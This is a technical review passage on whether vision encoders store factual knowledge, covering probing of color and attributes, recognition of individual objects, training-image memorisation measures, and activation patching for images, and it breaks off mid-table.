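This check rules out leftover color but not texture, because a blue strawberry has the same seeds and surface as a red one. Suppose the probe is trained on pictures of ferns and lettuces labeled "green" and then tested on a picture of spinach. It could output "green" because it learned to match leafy textures with that label. The encoder would then have supplied only a visual cue, as it may have done in the depth tests.

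Chen and colleagues acknowledge that greyscale pictures keep texture and material. They don't count this as a flaw, because they claim only that canonical color can be decoded through the encoder's representation of the object. That defence is fair, but it doesn't show that the encoder stores the color, since texture could explain at least part of the result.

Their best evidence that the signal depends on the object comes from a second probe, which identified the object in each picture. In the later layers of most encoders, the color probe predicted the canonical color of the object identified by the second probe in about 55–65% of cases, including cases where that identification was wrong. The two probes agreed more often than the color probe was correct. If an encoder's vector for a grey lime is similar to a lemon's, the color probe will tend to predict "yellow". This links the predicted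 color to what the object resembles, but it would also happen if the probe had learned "yellow" from labelled lemons and applied it to anything similar.

Other results suggest that the probe can predict an object's color without identifying the object exactly. MAE was clearly worse than the other encoders at naming objects but almost as good at predicting colors. The gap was even larger for the image encoder of mPLUG-Owl, a vision-language model. This encoder started as a version of CLIP, and further training together with a language model cut its accuracy from 64.4% to 7.0% on naming objects but only from 43.0% to 30.8% on colors, still more than twice the baseline. The probe could be using texture, but it could also be using broad categories, since a probe that can't distinguish a lime from a lemon may still detect a fruit.

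Chen and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained encoder in the main text or appendix. That comparison would show how well a probe can predict colors from whatever texture survives in random features. An encoder trained only on greyscale photographs would be even more informative, because it would learn about shapes, textures and kinds of object without any color input. If a probe predicted canonical colors from it just as well, the colors in the original experiment probably came from the probe's labels. The improvement with size doesn't show whether the colors came from the encoder or the labels, because larger encoders also represent objects and textures better.

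A network that produces colors itself avoids this problem. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) describes one that predicts the colors of a greyscale picture. The network could not restore the colors of a greyscale test chart, although the chart's patches differed in brightness. It did restore the colors of two vegetables that were about equally bright. Blurring the picture affected the result more than changing its brightness or contrast did, possibly because blurring removed the typical texture of a zucchini.

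Even if this network relies on texture, the link from the look of a zucchini to green must be in its own weights, because nobody trained a separate probe on color labels. The network passes all three tests for stored knowledge, at least for the vegetables in this small demonstration, because the color was missing from the input, the network learned it in training, and its output depends on it. The evidence for DINOv2 is weaker. The color was missing from its input too, but without a suitable comparison it's unclear whether the encoder or the probe supplied it, and nobody in these experiments checked whether DINOv2 uses it.

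### Taste, danger and use

Oneata and colleagues tested a much wider range of facts. They started from properties that people had listed when psychologists asked them to describe objects, and kept 278 attributes, such as "is dangerous", "tastes sweet" and "has 4 legs". Such lists have gaps, because people mention that a tiger has teeth but not that a cat does. To fill the gaps, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o whether each of 1,854 kinds of object commonly had each attribute, which took more than 515,000 queries. This raised the number of objects listed as tasting good from 28 to 335.

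To represent an object, they averaged an encoder's vectors over a set of photographs of it. They then trained a linear probe for each attribute and tested it on objects that the probe had not seen. Most objects lack any given attribute, so a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right. The researchers avoided this by using the score

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of objects with the attribute that the probe finds. A probe that never answers "yes" finds none of them and scores zero. From each score they subtracted what a probe would get by guessing at the right frequency, which came to 11.4 points on average. They call the result selectivity, although Hewitt and Liang's version subtracts the score on a control task instead.

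The table gives the average selectivity for some of the models. The two language models received a word instead of the photographs. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it. Gemma has 2 billion weights.

| Model | Training | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | None | 15.4 |
| MaxViT | 1,000 class labels | 29.0 |
| MAE | Images only | 35.6 |
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 |
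| DINOv2 | Images only | 44.5 |
| Swin-V2 | Described as images only | 47.0 |
| CLIP | Captions | 48.4 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 50.1 |

DINOv2 was trained without any text, yet it scores higher than GloVe and not far below Gemma. The untrained encoder also scores well above zero, so the color study needed the same comparison.

Oneata and colleagues found that image encoders, especially those trained with captions, generally beat fixed word vectors even on "functional" and "encyclopedic" attributes, such as what an object is for or where it comes from. To some extent, the encoders also beat the larger language models on these attributes. The team had expected image encoders to do well on visible attributes, such as color, and language models to do better on the other two kinds.

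This is less surprising if appearance is a good guide to use. Things for cutting tend to have blades, and things people wear are shaped to fit a body. A probe trained on almost 1,500 labelled objects can learn which appearances go with which uses, so the encoder only has to represent what the objects look like.

### A taste for food

Many attributes nearly coincide with a category, so a probe trained on the attribute may learn the category instead. For example, things that taste good or sweet are all foods, and an encoder can separate foods from tools and vehicles by appearance. A probe for "tastes good" may therefore have learned "is food". Similarly, "eats grass" applies only to a group of animals.

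Oneata and colleagues raise this problem and made a first attempt to measure it. For each attribute, they calculated how many of the objects that have it belong to a single broad category, and compared this with how well the probe did. The correlation was 0.55 for DINOv2, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.34 for the untrained encoder. Attributes that fit inside a category are thus easier for both kinds of model. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the differences between attributes, but the rest isn't necessarily knowledge of the attributes, because a probe could also rely on a narrower group, such as fruit, or combine several groups.

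The probes on Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder both wrongly predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths usually show a table. All the models shown in this example, including Gemma, wrongly predicted four legs for a kangaroo, as if it were a typical mammal.

Attributes shared by unrelated categories make a better test. Guns, tigers and some mushrooms are all dangerous, for example, but look nothing alike. On "is dangerous", Swin-V2 scored 38.7 and Gemma 51.0, whereas on "tastes sweet" Swin-V2 scored slightly higher, at 72.9 to Gemma's 71.8. This fits the idea that image encoders do well where an attribute matches a category and less well where it doesn't. However, this evidence comes from one attribute, and GPT-4o provided the labels, which may favour another language model on matters of opinion, such as whether a corkscrew is dangerous.

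Human ratings partly avoid that problem. Oneata and colleagues also trained probes to predict how strongly people associated 155 objects with attributes such as pain or brightness, on a seven-level scale. The typical error was 0.67 for Gemma, 0.80 for DINOv2 and 1.43 for the untrained encoder. Language models did relatively better here than on the 278 attributes, but DINOv2's error was still much closer to Gemma's than to the untrained encoder's.

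Canonical color is less open to this objection, because bananas, daffodils and some birds share a color without sharing a category. For taste, a fairer test would train and test the probe on foods alone, so that it had to separate cakes from soups. Even then, an encoder trained only on images would have no access to sweetness itself. It could learn what cakes look like, and the probe would learn from its labels that things that look like this are sweet.

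Facts about taste pass the first test because sweetness isn't visible. On the second test, training clearly gave DINOv2 something the untrained encoder lacks, but this may only be a better grouping of objects by appearance. Facts about an object's use are harder to judge even on the first test, because a photograph may show someone using it. The third test remains open for all these attributes because the researchers only read the vectors and never changed them.

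### Did Swin-V2 train without labels?

Swin-V2 scored highest among the encoders that Oneata and colleagues list as trained on images alone. They find this particularly surprising because they describe it as a self-supervised encoder that learned by filling in hidden image patches. They also suggest that training on labels may be harmful, since Swin-V2 beat versions of MaxViT trained on labels.

The version they used appears to have trained on labels after all. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021), which introduced the design, describes self-supervised training for a model with 3 billion weights. The Large version, which Oneata and colleagues tested, instead trained first on ImageNet-22K, which has 14 million photographs in 22,000 categories. Its developers reused the classification weights from this stage when they trained it on the smaller ImageNet. The download page for the exact file, Hugging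 Face's *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, also lists it under image classification. The color study used a smaller Swin-V2, whose model card, Hugging Face's *Swin Transformer v2 (tiny-sized model)*, gives code for sorting a picture into one of about 21,000 ImageNet classes.

If so, Swin-V2 can't be used to judge what an encoder learns without labels, and its lead over MaxViT isn't evidence about whether labels do harm. MaxViT, trained with 1,000 class labels, still scored below MAE, which trained on the same photographs without labels, but the two networks have different designs, so labels may not explain the gap. The best encoder trained without labels is then DINOv2, which scored 44.5, so the gap to Gemma is 5.3 points instead of 2.8. Encoders trained without labels still beat simple word vectors. The correction hardly matters for canonical color, because DINOv2 and MAE did at least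 as well as Swin-V2.

### Recognising one particular thing

The facts that researchers trace in language models are mostly about particular things, such as the Space Needle, rather than kinds of things. To hold a fact about a particular tower, an image encoder would first have to distinguish it from other towers, which pure vision models do well.

Siméoni and colleagues gave encoders a photograph of a place and ranked other photographs by how similar their vectors were to that photograph's vector. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that all the photographs of the same place ranked above the rest. The first two tests use landmarks in Oxford and Paris. The third matches modern street views of Amsterdam with old archival photographs.

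| Encoder | Training | Oxford | Paris | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 60.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 58.2 | 84.6 | 48.9 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 32.7 | 68.9 | 23.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 25.1 | 60.9 | 15.5 |

The encoders trained without captions did far better, as they did with museum artworks. On attributes, by contrast, captions gave a small lead.

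However, matching two photographs of a thing doesn't require earlier knowledge of it. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, used 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarfs in the Polish city of Wrocław, many of them made in series with a shared style. For each photograph, Kargın looked for the most similar one among the others. DINOv2 found the right dwarf 93.1% of the time and MAE 46.8%. Some matches were easy because the same person had taken both photographs, perhaps on the same day. When Kargın excluded other photographs by the same photographer, DINOv2 scored 81.8% and CLIP 54.1% on the photographs that still had a possible match.

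The dwarfs' names came from the labelled collection, just as class names come from a probe. DINOv2 could find the right dwarf even if its training had never included that statue, much as a person can match two photographs of a stranger. Kargın also removed all the photographs of a dwarf from the collection before searching for it. A similarity threshold that accepted 90% of searches for dwarfs in the collection also accepted 38.3% of searches for missing ones, each time with the wrong name.

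Recognising an individual is therefore a skill, like recognising a dog. The weights store a way of comparing pictures that picks up small differences and ignores changes of light and angle. By the second test, the dwarf's name isn't stored knowledge, because the encoder didn't learn it in training. Likewise, an encoder can match two photographs of a person's face without having stored whose face it is.

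Recognising a region is harder, because two photographs from one country may have no object in common. *OpenStreetView-5M* (2024) tests this on street-level photographs from around the world, using a frozen encoder and a small network trained to turn its vectors into coordinates. All test photographs were at least a kilometre from the training ones, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising a street. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the network placed 46.9% of photographs in the right country and 10.7% in the right region, such as a state. With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it placed 20.8% in the right country, compared with 20.0% for guessing the location of a random training photograph.

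DINOv2 evidently represents features that differ between countries, perhaps plants, road markings or building styles. The comparison with ResNet50 suggests that not every trained encoder does this, though DINOv2 also has 13 times as many weights. But the small network learned which features go with which country by training on millions of photographs with known coordinates. DINOv2 may have stored what a Finnish road looks like without linking it to Finland's location.

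### The Eiffel Tower and the year 1889

An encoder that gives every photograph of the Eiffel Tower a similar vector can recognise the tower without storing the year it was completed, 1889. The encoder would match the photographs equally well if the tower dated from 1920.

A probe might still return a year close to 1889. Iron lattice towers are typical of a certain period, so a probe trained on the dates of other buildings could estimate the year from the style. A correct answer would then show that the encoder represents architectural style. To tell whether the answer comes from style or memory, a researcher needs cases where the two would give different dates.

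One test is whether a model dates famous buildings more accurately than obscure ones. Famous buildings should have appeared more often in its training data, so higher accuracy on them suggests that the model has stored their dates. Estimating dates from style should not produce this advantage. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on photographs of 55,546 buildings, measuring fame by views of each building's Wikipedia page. The table gives the percentage of buildings that a model dated to within five years. "Obscure" means fewer than 100 views in a year, and "famous" means more than 100,000.

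| Model | Obscure | Famous |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained to predict dates | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), trained to predict dates | 16.6 | 12.7 |
| CLIP, no further training | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (a vision-language model) | 24.2 | 58.4 |

Gemini did much better on famous buildings, as we would expect if it recalled their dates. The image classifiers did worse on them, which Szu-Tu and colleagues attribute to mixed styles and renovations. This suggests that the classifiers estimated dates from appearance. A pure vision model might still be able to store dates, but these classifiers were never given the test buildings' dates, because no building appeared in both the training and test sets. CLIP's failure is more interesting because its training captions could have included dates. But captions may rarely give the year of construction, and CLIP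 may be poor at connecting pictures with numbers.

Copies of buildings would make another good test. Las Vegas has a half-size Eiffel Tower that opened in 1999. A probe that relies on style should give the two towers similar dates, but one that reads stored dates could give them different dates if the encoder can tell the towers apart. The probe's training data would have to exclude both towers, because otherwise a correct answer might come from the labels.

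A pure vision model could in principle learn the date from writing in its training pictures, such as plaques and posters. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the largest DINOv3 models place the printed names of many countries close to those of their capitals. These models can therefore learn some facts this way. A researcher could print different years on neutral photographs and check whether DINOv3's vector for the Eiffel Tower is closer to "1889" than to "1887" or "1901". The photographs of the tower would have to contain no writing, and the pattern would have to hold for many buildings and disappear in an untrained network. That would be good evidence on the first two tests. For the third, the researcher would also need to change the part of the vector that carries the year and find some output that changes with it.

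## Is remembering a training image like recalling a fact?

An encoder would probably need many photographs to learn the Eiffel Tower's date from plaques and posters, but encoders can also retain details of a single training photograph that similar pictures would not have taught them. This is called instance memorisation. It resembles recalling a fact because part of the picture can bring back the rest, much as "The capital of Ireland is" brings back "Dublin". For example, some encoders, given only the water from a training photograph, compute a vector that reveals the black swan swimming on it.

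### The déjà vu test

An encoder that has memorised nothing can still guess from water that a picture shows a water bird, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorisation. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, call such guesses correlation. They count an association in a training picture as memorised only if encoders trained on similar pictures, but not that one, would be unlikely to make it. Their test therefore compares an encoder trained on the picture with one that wasn't.

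1. The researchers choose two sets of ImageNet photographs, A and B, and train one encoder on each in the same way. Each photograph they will test belongs to only one set. They keep another 500,000 labelled photographs out of both.
2. From a test photograph in set A, they cut the largest crop that contains none of the object. People had already drawn boxes around the objects in these photographs.
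3. Encoder A turns the crop into a vector. A k-NN classifier finds the 100 closest photographs among the 500,000, and their most common label is the guess at the missing object.
4. Encoder B processes the same crop. It never trained on this photograph, so its accuracy shows how much the background gives away.

One crop from a photograph of a dam showed only water. With encoder A, the closest photographs were all of dams, while with encoder B they included sea turtles and submarines. A crop from a different photograph included some of the dam's concrete, and with both encoders the closest photographs showed dams.

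To summarise many such cases, Meehan and colleagues take the $p$% of crops for which the neighbours' labels agree most, separately for each encoder, and compare the accuracy of the guesses:

$$\text{déjà vu score}(p) = \mathrm{acc}_A(p) - \mathrm{acc}_B(p)$$

They usually set $p$ to 20. For VICReg, the guesses from encoder A were right for nearly 95% of the most confident 1% of crops. Across all the tested photographs, each case has one of four outcomes:

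| | Encoder B right | Encoder B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder A right** | Correlation | Memorised, or a lucky guess (over 15%) |
| **Encoder A wrong** | Lucky guess by B (under 5%) | No association |

Lucky guesses should be about equally common for both encoders, so Meehan and colleagues subtract 5% from 15% and conclude that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training images.

These figures are for 1,000 passes through the training data, as in the original VICReg and SimCLR papers. Between 250 and 1,000 passes, the déjà vu score rose from under 10% to over 30%. Yet the usual measure of overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training images and its accuracy on new ones, changed by only a few points. The score was about the same for 100,000 training images as for 500,000.

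The training method made a large difference to how much an encoder memorised. A supervised classifier scored 8.9, SimCLR 10.0 and DINO 14.5, while VICReg and a related method, Barlow Twins, both scored above 30. Linear probes did about equally well on SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' encoders, so a good probe score is a poor indicator of how much an encoder has memorised.

Some memories were more detailed than a class label. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but some crops had only European badgers as neighbours and others had only American badgers, matching the species in the training photograph. These hand-picked examples show that an encoder can retain such details, but not how often it does.

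### Where the memory sits in VICReg

Most of these results come from the output of the projection head, which users discard after training. The loss applies directly to this output, so memorisation should be strongest there. When Meehan and colleagues repeated the test on each layer of VICReg's head, they found almost all the memorisation in the last two layers and close to none at the encoder's output. The 10% figure therefore describes the network during training, not the encoder people use afterwards.

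The encoder still contributes to the memory. The head receives only the encoder's vector, so the vector for this stretch of water must differ from the vectors for others. The head's weights may then store the link from this water to a dam.

SimCLR has a shorter head, and its encoder showed about as much memorisation as the head. With the encoder alone, crops of plain water still led to photographs of dams. Discarding the head therefore doesn't reliably remove memorisation.

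The test is also hard to apply to the encoders people download, because it requires training a second one. This is infeasible for large released models, as Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*. They developed simpler ways to estimate, without retraining, what can be inferred from the background alone. They found that released models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on part of the data. So the VICReg results are probably a poor guide to the average released encoder, although a low average doesn't rule out strong memorisation of a few images.

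### Measuring memorisation without labels

The déjà vu test needs labelled photographs and detects only links between a background and an object. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, SSLMem, that needs no labels. If an encoder has memorised a picture, its vectors for two altered copies of it should be closer together than those from an encoder that never trained on that picture.

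Let $f$ be an encoder trained on picture $x$ and $g$ one trained without it. Let $x'$ and $x''$ be two altered copies of $x$, and $d$ the distance between two vectors. Then

$$a_f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x'), f(x''))\big], \qquad \mathrm{SSLMem}(x) = a_g(x) - a_f(x)$$

In theory, each term is also an average over many training runs. In practice, the researchers train one pair of encoders that differ in 5,000 pictures, and repeat this three times. To compare encoders, they rescale the score:

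$$\mathrm{SSLMem}'(x) = \frac{a_g(x) - a_f(x)}{a_g(x) + a_f(x)}$$

An MAE trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average score of 0.307. The copies of a picture with that score are about 1.9 times as far apart in $g$ as in $f$. Unusual pictures tended to have the highest scores. But pictures that neither encoder had trained on averaged 0.10, when they should have averaged about zero, so a small positive score is weak evidence of memory.

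SSLMem and the déjà vu test can rank models differently. On CIFAR10, MAE had a lower SSLMem than DINO (0.307 vs. 0.334) but a higher déjà vu rate (27.4% vs. 25.5%). The researchers suggest that MAE's heavy masking creates strong links between pieces of background and the object. The déjà vu test is better for a comparison with facts, because SSLMem measures how stable a picture's vectors are when the picture changes, not whether the encoder can recover missing content.

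SSLMem does have the advantage that researchers can apply it to every layer. In their study of localisation, Wang and colleagues average the rescaled score over $n$ training pictures, using the outputs $f^l$ and $g^l$ of layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{LayerMem}(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{SSLMem}'_{f^l,\,g^l}(x_i)$$

Each layer's output depends on all the layers before it, so they also report how much each layer adds:

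$$\Delta\mathrm{LayerMem}(l) = \mathrm{LayerMem}(l) - \mathrm{LayerMem}(l-1)$$

In a small convolutional network trained with SimCLR, LayerMem, a measure of memorisation in each layer, rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. Every layer added a similar amount, about 0.03, so memorisation wasn't concentrated in any one layer. However, only 16 of the 100 most memorised pictures in the first layer were also among the top 100 in the last.

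In the last block of a small vision transformer trained as an MAE, the score was 0.281 after the attention part and 0.303 after the fully connected part. Comparing these scores directly favors the fully connected part, because it comes second and its score includes what attention added. It is fairer to compare how much each part raised the score, which was about 0.022 for the fully connected part and about 0.010 for attention.

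Wang and colleagues see a parallel with language models, where researchers have also found memory in the fully connected parts, but the parallel is loose. In a standard vision transformer, the fully connected part has about twice as many weights as attention, which might explain a difference of this size. Also, facts about a subject seem to enter a language model's vectors in the early and middle layers, whereas LayerMem keeps rising through the final layer.

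### Units that respond to one image

Dai and colleagues traced facts in BERT to a few neurons each. The closest counterpart for image memories is UnitMem, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one training picture to all the others. Let $\mu_u(x)$ be the average activity of unit $u$ over altered copies of picture $x$. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest such value for any picture and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average for the remaining pictures, then

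$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u) = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The score is 1 if only one picture activates the unit and 0 if all pictures activate it equally. Wang and colleagues found high-scoring units in every layer of the networks they tested.

A unit that has memorised nothing can also get a high UnitMem score. Suppose a researcher uses 10,000 photographs, 100 from each of 100 classes, and a unit has an activity of 0.9 for every lobster and 0 for everything else. Then $\mu_{\max}$ is 0.9. The other 99 lobsters raise the average for the remaining photographs to only 99 × 0.9 / 9,999, or about 0.009. UnitMem is therefore 0.891 / 0.909, or about 0.98, which is almost the same score that a unit would get if it had memorised a single lobster photograph.

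Wang and colleagues give two replies. The first relies on another measure, ClassMem, which has the same formula as UnitMem but uses the unit's average activity for each class instead of each picture. The lobster detector has a ClassMem of 1, slightly above its UnitMem. In a SimCLR network tested on 10,000 photographs from 100 classes, most units had a higher UnitMem than ClassMem. In the later layers of a supervised network with the same design, most had a higher ClassMem.

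This is good evidence that most units in the SimCLR network weren't class detectors. But a unit can respond to a feature that occurs in many classes, such as stripes. The scores below are for idealised units whose activity is either 0.9 or 0.

| The unit responds to | UnitMem | ClassMem |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 100 photographs of one class | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One striped photograph in each class | 0.98 | 0.00 |

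A stripe detector thus shows the pattern that Wang and colleagues found in SimCLR. A unit that had memorised one picture and was slightly active for all the others would show it too, so we can't distinguish these cases by comparing the two measures.

The second reply, in the paper's appendix, tests whether high-scoring units are just wheel detectors. If they were, their scores should drop when almost every picture contains a wheel, because all the pictures would activate them. The researchers calculated UnitMem on 1,000 pictures from all classes, then on 1,000 pictures of trucks, planes and cars, and then on cars alone. The average in the last layer hardly changed, at 0.409, 0.385 and 0.397. They conclude that the units respond to features unique to individual images.

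The experiment shows that the high scores don't come mainly from wheel or car detectors. It doesn't rule out detectors for rarer things, such as taxi signs or cars seen from above, which would score high even among cars.

The first layer gives another reason for doubt. One unit there scored 0.845 in the wheel experiment, which means that the picture that activated it most did so about 12 times as strongly as the average picture. In the small network that the study mostly uses, a first-layer unit has only 28 weights and processes squares of 3 × 3 pixels, so it can hardly hold a memory of a particular photograph. More likely, that picture contained an unusual amount of some color or edge.

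Later work by the same group also suggests that class detectors can be mistaken for memories. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) compared three networks in *Captured by Captions* and found the highest UnitMem in the late layers of the supervised one. They interpret this as memory of individual pictures, but the earlier study had found mostly class detectors in late supervised layers.

Researchers could test whether a unit has memorized a picture or detects a feature in it by comparing UnitMem in two encoders, one trained without the picture. If the unit still preferred that picture in the encoder trained without it, it would be a feature detector. But the same unit may not play the same role in a separately trained network, so researchers would have to match units first or continue training from a shared starting point.

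Wang and colleagues tested whether the encoder uses these units, by setting some of them to zero and training a linear probe on what remained. The table gives the probe's accuracy on CIFAR10, which was 70.44% with no units set to zero.

| Units removed in each layer | Highest UnitMem | Random | Lowest UnitMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.04 | 58.09 | 62.58 |
| 20% | 48.30 | 51.34 | 54.84 |

High-scoring units evidently matter more to accuracy than others, but accuracy was measured on new pictures, and a unit that responded to only one training picture should have little effect on those. The result is easier to explain if many of these units detect rare features that also appear in new pictures. A direct test of memory would remove the units that respond most strongly to one photograph and check whether the encoder loses its memory of that photograph but keeps its memory of others.

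### Does memorisation help with new images?

Wang and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy differently, arguing that encoders need memorisation to do well on new pictures. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues had tested this in their earlier study. They trained an MAE on 25,000 CIFAR10 pictures and removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorised ones. This lowered a linear probe's accuracy more than removing the same number at random, including when they tested the probe on two other datasets.

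There was also a small effect on labelling every pixel of a scene. An MAE trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned for this task scored 45.4 out of 100. Removing 20,000 memorised images before training reduced the score to 43.8, while removing 20,000 random ones reduced it to 44.4.

A common explanation for why networks memorise training images comes from Vitaly Feldman's work on supervised learning. Large collections contain many rare kinds of picture, some with only one or two examples. If a collection has a single photograph of a three-wheeled car, a network has to retain what is distinctive about that photograph to recognise the next such car. On this account, the same stored information is both a memory of one image and the network's only knowledge of that category.

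The removal experiment doesn't quite show this, because it removes the photographs as well as the memory of them. An encoder may do worse on unusual pictures simply because it has never trained on any. The researchers also added a penalty to the loss that pushed the vectors of altered copies apart. Memorisation and accuracy both fell, but the penalty also reduces the similarity that makes the vectors useful.

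Other results suggest that encoders memorise more than they need. In the same study, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred passes through the data while memorisation continued to rise. Meehan and colleagues also sharply reduced déjà vu by changing one setting in VICReg's loss, with very little effect on the probe's accuracy. Retaining some unusual pictures probably helps, but this evidence doesn't show that good performance requires memorisation.

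### Memories in models trained with captions

With CLIP, researchers can use a caption as the cue instead of a crop. CLIP's memories are hard to read because it has no decoder to turn its vectors back into pictures or sentences (*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, therefore used a test much like the original déjà vu test. They took the caption of a training picture, found the closest pictures in a public collection, and checked whether these contained the same objects as the training picture. They used a second model, trained without that picture, to measure how much could be inferred from the caption alone.

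The model retained information about objects in the training images that the captions didn't mention. The effect was significant even for a version of CLIP trained on 50 million image-caption pairs. Masking random words in the captions during training reduced it considerably.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues developed a measure for CLIP that doesn't require a public collection, called CLIPMem. For a picture $I$ with caption $T$, they first calculate how well model $f$ matches the two, compared with unrelated captions $t$ and pictures $i$:

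$$A(f,I,T) = \mathrm{sim}(I,T) - \mathbb{E}_t\,[\mathrm{sim}(I,t)] - \mathbb{E}_i\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,T)]$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors that $f$ computes. CLIPMem is the difference between a model $f$ trained on the pair and a model $g$ trained without it:

$$\mathrm{CLIPMem}(I,T) = A(f,I,T) - A(g,I,T)$$

The 500 pictures with shuffled captions had an average memorisation score (CLIPMem) of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for pictures with the right captions. The model can't work out a wrong caption from other examples, so it can only match it to its picture by memorising the pair.

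Some of these memories can harm the model. Removing the 100 most memorised pairs from one training set improved CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but removing the 800 most memorised lowered it more than removing 800 random pairs did. The researchers suggest that the most memorised pairs are mostly mistakes, while the next most memorised are unusual but correct. Training with several captions per picture reduced memorisation and raised accuracy slightly.

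Captions also change which pictures a model memorises. The group trained a DINO encoder, which uses no captions, on the same photographs. Its 500 most memorised photographs included only 47 of the 500 that the caption-trained encoder had memorised most.

Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, extend the approach to models that combine pictures and text with sound or video. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the model's vector for the $j$-th form of example $x$, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is an unrelated example, they calculate

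$$\mathrm{CMC}(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \phi_j(x)\cdot\phi_k(x) \;-\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_h \sum_{j,k} \phi_j(x)\cdot\phi_k(h)$$

MultiMem also measures memorisation by comparing a model trained on an example with one trained without it. The most memorised examples were those whose sound, pictures and text were only weakly related. Adding noise during training to the vectors of the 5% most memorised examples raised one model's success at finding matching items from 36.9% to 43.3%. Adding the same noise to randomly chosen examples raised it only to 37.2%.

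### How far the comparison with facts holds

The case for calling a memorised image a stored fact rests on the déjà vu test. A crop of plain water doesn't show the dam, so the information about the dam isn't in the input. The second encoder, which was trained on similar photographs but not that one, fails the test, so the information must have come from training on that photograph. This check is stricter than a comparison with an untrained network, because the second encoder has learned everything that can be learned from similar photographs.

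It is less clear whether the model uses the information. The memory does affect the output vector, and it can't have come from a probe, because the method doesn't train one. But in VICReg the memory mainly affects the projection head's output, and none of these studies tested what else changes when one memory is removed.

Many facts are as arbitrary as these memories. A network can't infer from general knowledge about countries that Ireland's capital is Dublin, any more than it can infer from knowing about lakes that a certain photograph included a black swan. It can only get either right by retaining it. Some memorised photographs even record a fact about the world. For example, Meehan and colleagues warn that an encoder could link a person's face to the place where they were photographed.

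The comparison is weaker when querying the model, because a researcher can change the relation in a text prompt while keeping the subject, but can use a crop only to find out what else was in the picture. The crop's nearest neighbours may reveal a badger's species as well as its class, but the researcher can't ask for one without the other.

These studies also lack a good equivalent of a paraphrase. Another crop of the same photograph contains some of the same pixels or was at least taken at the same moment, so it is closer to quoting a different part of the same sentence. None of the studies tried a better equivalent, such as a new photograph of the same lake on another day. If that also led to black swans, the encoder would have stored something about the lake and not just about one picture.

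Remembering a training image is more like continuing a passage from the training data word for word, as language models can do, than like recalling a fact. Meehan and colleagues make this comparison, citing work in which language models completed training text that contained home addresses. A model can complete such a passage without being able to answer a question about it. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found that models had encoded some facts they could not recall.

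The measures also score facts and memories differently. They all depend on what changes when one training example, or a small group of them, is missing. A language model has usually been trained on thousands of documents that name the capital of Ireland, so removing one would make no difference and the fact would score about zero. An encoder's knowledge that bananas are yellow, if it has any, would score zero for the same reason. The déjà vu test is therefore good at finding what an encoder kept from one photograph, but it treats anything the encoder learned from many photographs as correlation and excludes it.

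## How can activation patching work without a text prompt?

Comparing two separately trained networks can show that one of them retained a photograph, but not whether it uses what it retained. Activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another, can test this within a single network.

Activation patching works with images as well as text, but with an image, researchers have to decide what to corrupt, where to patch and what to measure, all of which a text prompt would settle. The result can depend on each of these choices.

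### A worked example

Suppose an image classifier receives a photograph of a zebra on grass. The researcher makes a second picture with a horse in the zebra's place, and measures the classifier's score for "zebra" minus its score for "horse". This difference $D$ is 6 for the zebra picture (the clean run) and −2 for the horse picture (the corrupted run). In a third run, the classifier processes the horse picture again, but at one layer the researcher overwrites the vectors of some image patches with those from the zebra run. The difference rises to 4. The recovery is

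$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{4-(-2)}{6-(-2)} = 0.75$$

Copying the vectors reversed three quarters of the swap's effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023) use the same measure in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* for prompt pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They recommend score differences over probabilities, partly because measuring probabilities can fail to reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

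Recoveries from different places needn't add up to 1. If two groups of image patches both carry information about the stripes, copying either group may restore most of the difference. A group that the network uses may also restore nothing when copied alone, because the other positions still carry information about the horse.

### How to corrupt a picture

Researchers have used four main kinds of corruption.

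| Method | What happens to the object | What happens to the rest of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | Often remains recognisable | Gets worse along with the object |
| Masking | Disappears, though the mask may show its outline | Stays the same, but next to an unnatural blank |
| Inpainting | Gives way to plausible background | Stays the same only if the editing program changes nothing else |
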